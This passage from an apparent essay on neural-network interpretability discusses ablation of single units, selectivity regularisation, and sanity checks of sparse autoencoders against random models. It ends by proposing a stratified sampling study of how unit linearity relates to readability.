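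The average over all classes can also hide a unit's contribution. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

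In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy would be sizeable even if ablation only added noise. The place dataset has 200 test images per class. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right on 5% of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the largest drop would typically be about 5 points. Drops of 20 or 50 points are far larger than that, but noise could account for much of some drops just over 10 points.

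Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing the unit affects overall accuracy, but they found that it predicts the largest drop in accuracy for any single class well. How closely a unit matched a labelled visual concept also predicted this largest drop, though less strongly. This measure is closer than selectivity to what people mean by "readable".

Ablation has a further limit, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it. If several units carry the same information, removing one may change little even though the information is essential. Nor can ablation show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They minimised

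loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity),

so that a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α discourages them.

Discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. The selectivity did not seem to have shifted into combinations of units. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, significantly reduced accuracy in every network tested.

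Someone who wants to explain why an existing network recognises bedrooms should look at the bed unit, because the network uses it. But a network designer can't assume that a new network needs such units, or that adding more of them has no drawbacks. This is a reason for caution about training simpler units, although selectivity and linearity are different properties. Repeating the experiment with a penalty on changes in the gradient would show the drawbacks of linearity.

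### Trivial but readable features

A high interpretability score may also mean that a feature is trivial. People and automated judges may do best with features that respond to something obvious. If these features need no learned computation, favouring readable features could draw attention away from what the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, made versions with random weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of each version. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each token (a word or part of a word).

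A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activated it. To score the explanation, a language model was given pieces of text with some tokens marked and judged which markings fitted the explanation. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, explanations scored noticeably lower in the random versions than in the trained ones.

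Heap and colleagues also found that features in trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low. A feature that responds to only one token is very easy to explain, and a random network can have one because each token enters the network as its own fixed pattern.

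This supports the objection's claim that readable features can be trivial, but only indirectly for image networks, because Heap and colleagues had language models judge the features of other language models and used no feature visualisations. They argue that high average scores do not prove that sparse autoencoders find learned features, but they don't claim that the autoencoders fail to find them. Training did raise the average score during the first epoch in the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tracked.

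A trivial feature may still matter. A network can use a colour detector to tell ripe fruit from unripe, even if an untrained network has similar detectors. A sensible precaution is to score an untrained copy of the same network and report both results. Leavitt and Morcos describe how a similar check exposed a flaw in many heatmap methods, which produced nearly the same heatmaps after researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones.

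### Leaving single units for other directions

Choosing which units to favour may seem pointless if single units are the wrong thing to study. Researchers could instead look for better directions in a layer's activation space.

There is some reason to keep studying single units, because training seems to have aligned some human concepts with them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by randomly rotating the coordinate axes. The rotated layer contains the same information, but each new axis mixes many of the old units. The more the axes rotated, the fewer of them matched human concepts.

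Single units are easier to interpret than random directions, but other directions may be better still. In *Local vs distributed representations*, the original version of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used human participants to compare single neurons with features spread sparsely over a layer, and concluded that the distributed features are the better basis for interpretation. These features also contributed more to the network's decisions, which partly answers the worry that readable features might be unimportant.

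The question about simplicity remains after a change of basis, though. A direction, like a unit, is a function that turns an image into a number, so it has a gradient angle and the theorems apply to it. It can be simpler or more complicated than the units it combines. For example, suppose z is a weighted sum of pixels, and two units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Each has a bend at zero. Their difference is z, which is exactly linear, while their sum is |z|, which is further from linear than either unit. If distributed features are easier to interpret, it could be because they mix fewer concepts, because they are closer to linear, or both.

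Klindt and colleagues' directions may also have been more consistent than single units mainly in simple properties such as colour. In the early layer they studied, the directions' advantage was largest when the researchers judged similarity between images by average colour, smaller when they used textures, and smallest when they used object categories.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about language models. They restricted what sparse autoencoders could learn during training. One version kept the directions fixed at random values, and another kept them within about 37° of random starting directions. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. Readable directions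 are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so this is also a selection bias, and it arises before the researcher chooses anything.

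Automated scores can't easily settle which directions are best for images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain features of vision sparse autoencoders from captions of image patches. The language model then predicted each feature's activation for new patches, and the researchers checked the resulting score in a user study. The standard measures of an autoencoder's quality did not correlate with this score or with one another.

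One practical advantage of single units is that a trained network's channels are the same for everyone who studies it, whereas the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds can depend heavily on its random starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that this kind of stability is necessary for testing claims about a network's internal faults. Such a claim, it argues, must concern a stable causal unit, with predictable effects when researchers intervene on it.

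### A stratified sample

To learn about simple units without ignoring the others, a researcher can sample units at random from groups with different degrees of linearity. The researcher would first calculate the early gradient angle, with n = 2, for every unit in the network. To make the angles comparable, they should put all activations on a common scale and use the same random transformation at both steps.

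Next, the researcher sorts the units within each layer by angle and divides them into quarters. Sorting within layers separates the effect of linearity from that of depth. The researcher then draws units at random from every quarter and keeps them even if their visualisations are ugly or confusing. The researcher should also fix the visualisation settings, or the rule for choosing them, before anyone sees the images.

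People would judge every sampled unit in the forced-choice task, with visualisations and with natural exemplars. The study should report the average score for each quarter, and combine them only by weighting each quarter by its share of the network's units:

network average = 0.25s₁ + 0.25s₂ + 0.25s₃ + 0.25s₄,

where s₁ to s₄ are the averages for the four quarters, from most to least linear.

With the weights, researchers can study a larger number of simple units without distorting the result. Suppose the four quarters average 0.82, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.68, starting with the most linear, and the study includes 60 units from the most linear quarter but only 8 from each of the others. The plain average over all 84 units is 0.79, while the weighted average is 0.75, the correct figure for the network. However, 8 units give only a rough estimate for each of the less linear quarters.

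A study with 21 units in each quarter would be no larger than the existing ones. If the correlation is −0.36, the most and least linear quarters should differ by about 14 percentage points, or three standard errors. If it is −0.2, the expected difference is about 8 points, and the study would need around 70 units per quarter for that difference to be three standard errors.

Ablating the same units would show whether the simple ones matter as much as the others. The researcher should record the drop in accuracy for each class as well as overall, as Zhou and colleagues did. To avoid mistaking noise for importance, they could use half of the test images to find the class whose accuracy drops most, and the other half to measure that drop. Scoring units chosen in the same way from an untrained copy of the network would show how much of each quarter's readability exists without training.

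If the scores barely differ between quarters, there is no reason to favour simple units. If they fall steadily as the angle grows, researchers could label each visualisation with the accuracy people achieved in its quarter, and so use linearity to judge how far to trust it. If the least linear units also cause the largest drops when ablated, a programme that studied only simple units would miss much of what the network depends on. Repeating the study on a network trained for greater linearity would show whether the scores rise in every quarter, and how much accuracy the network loses.
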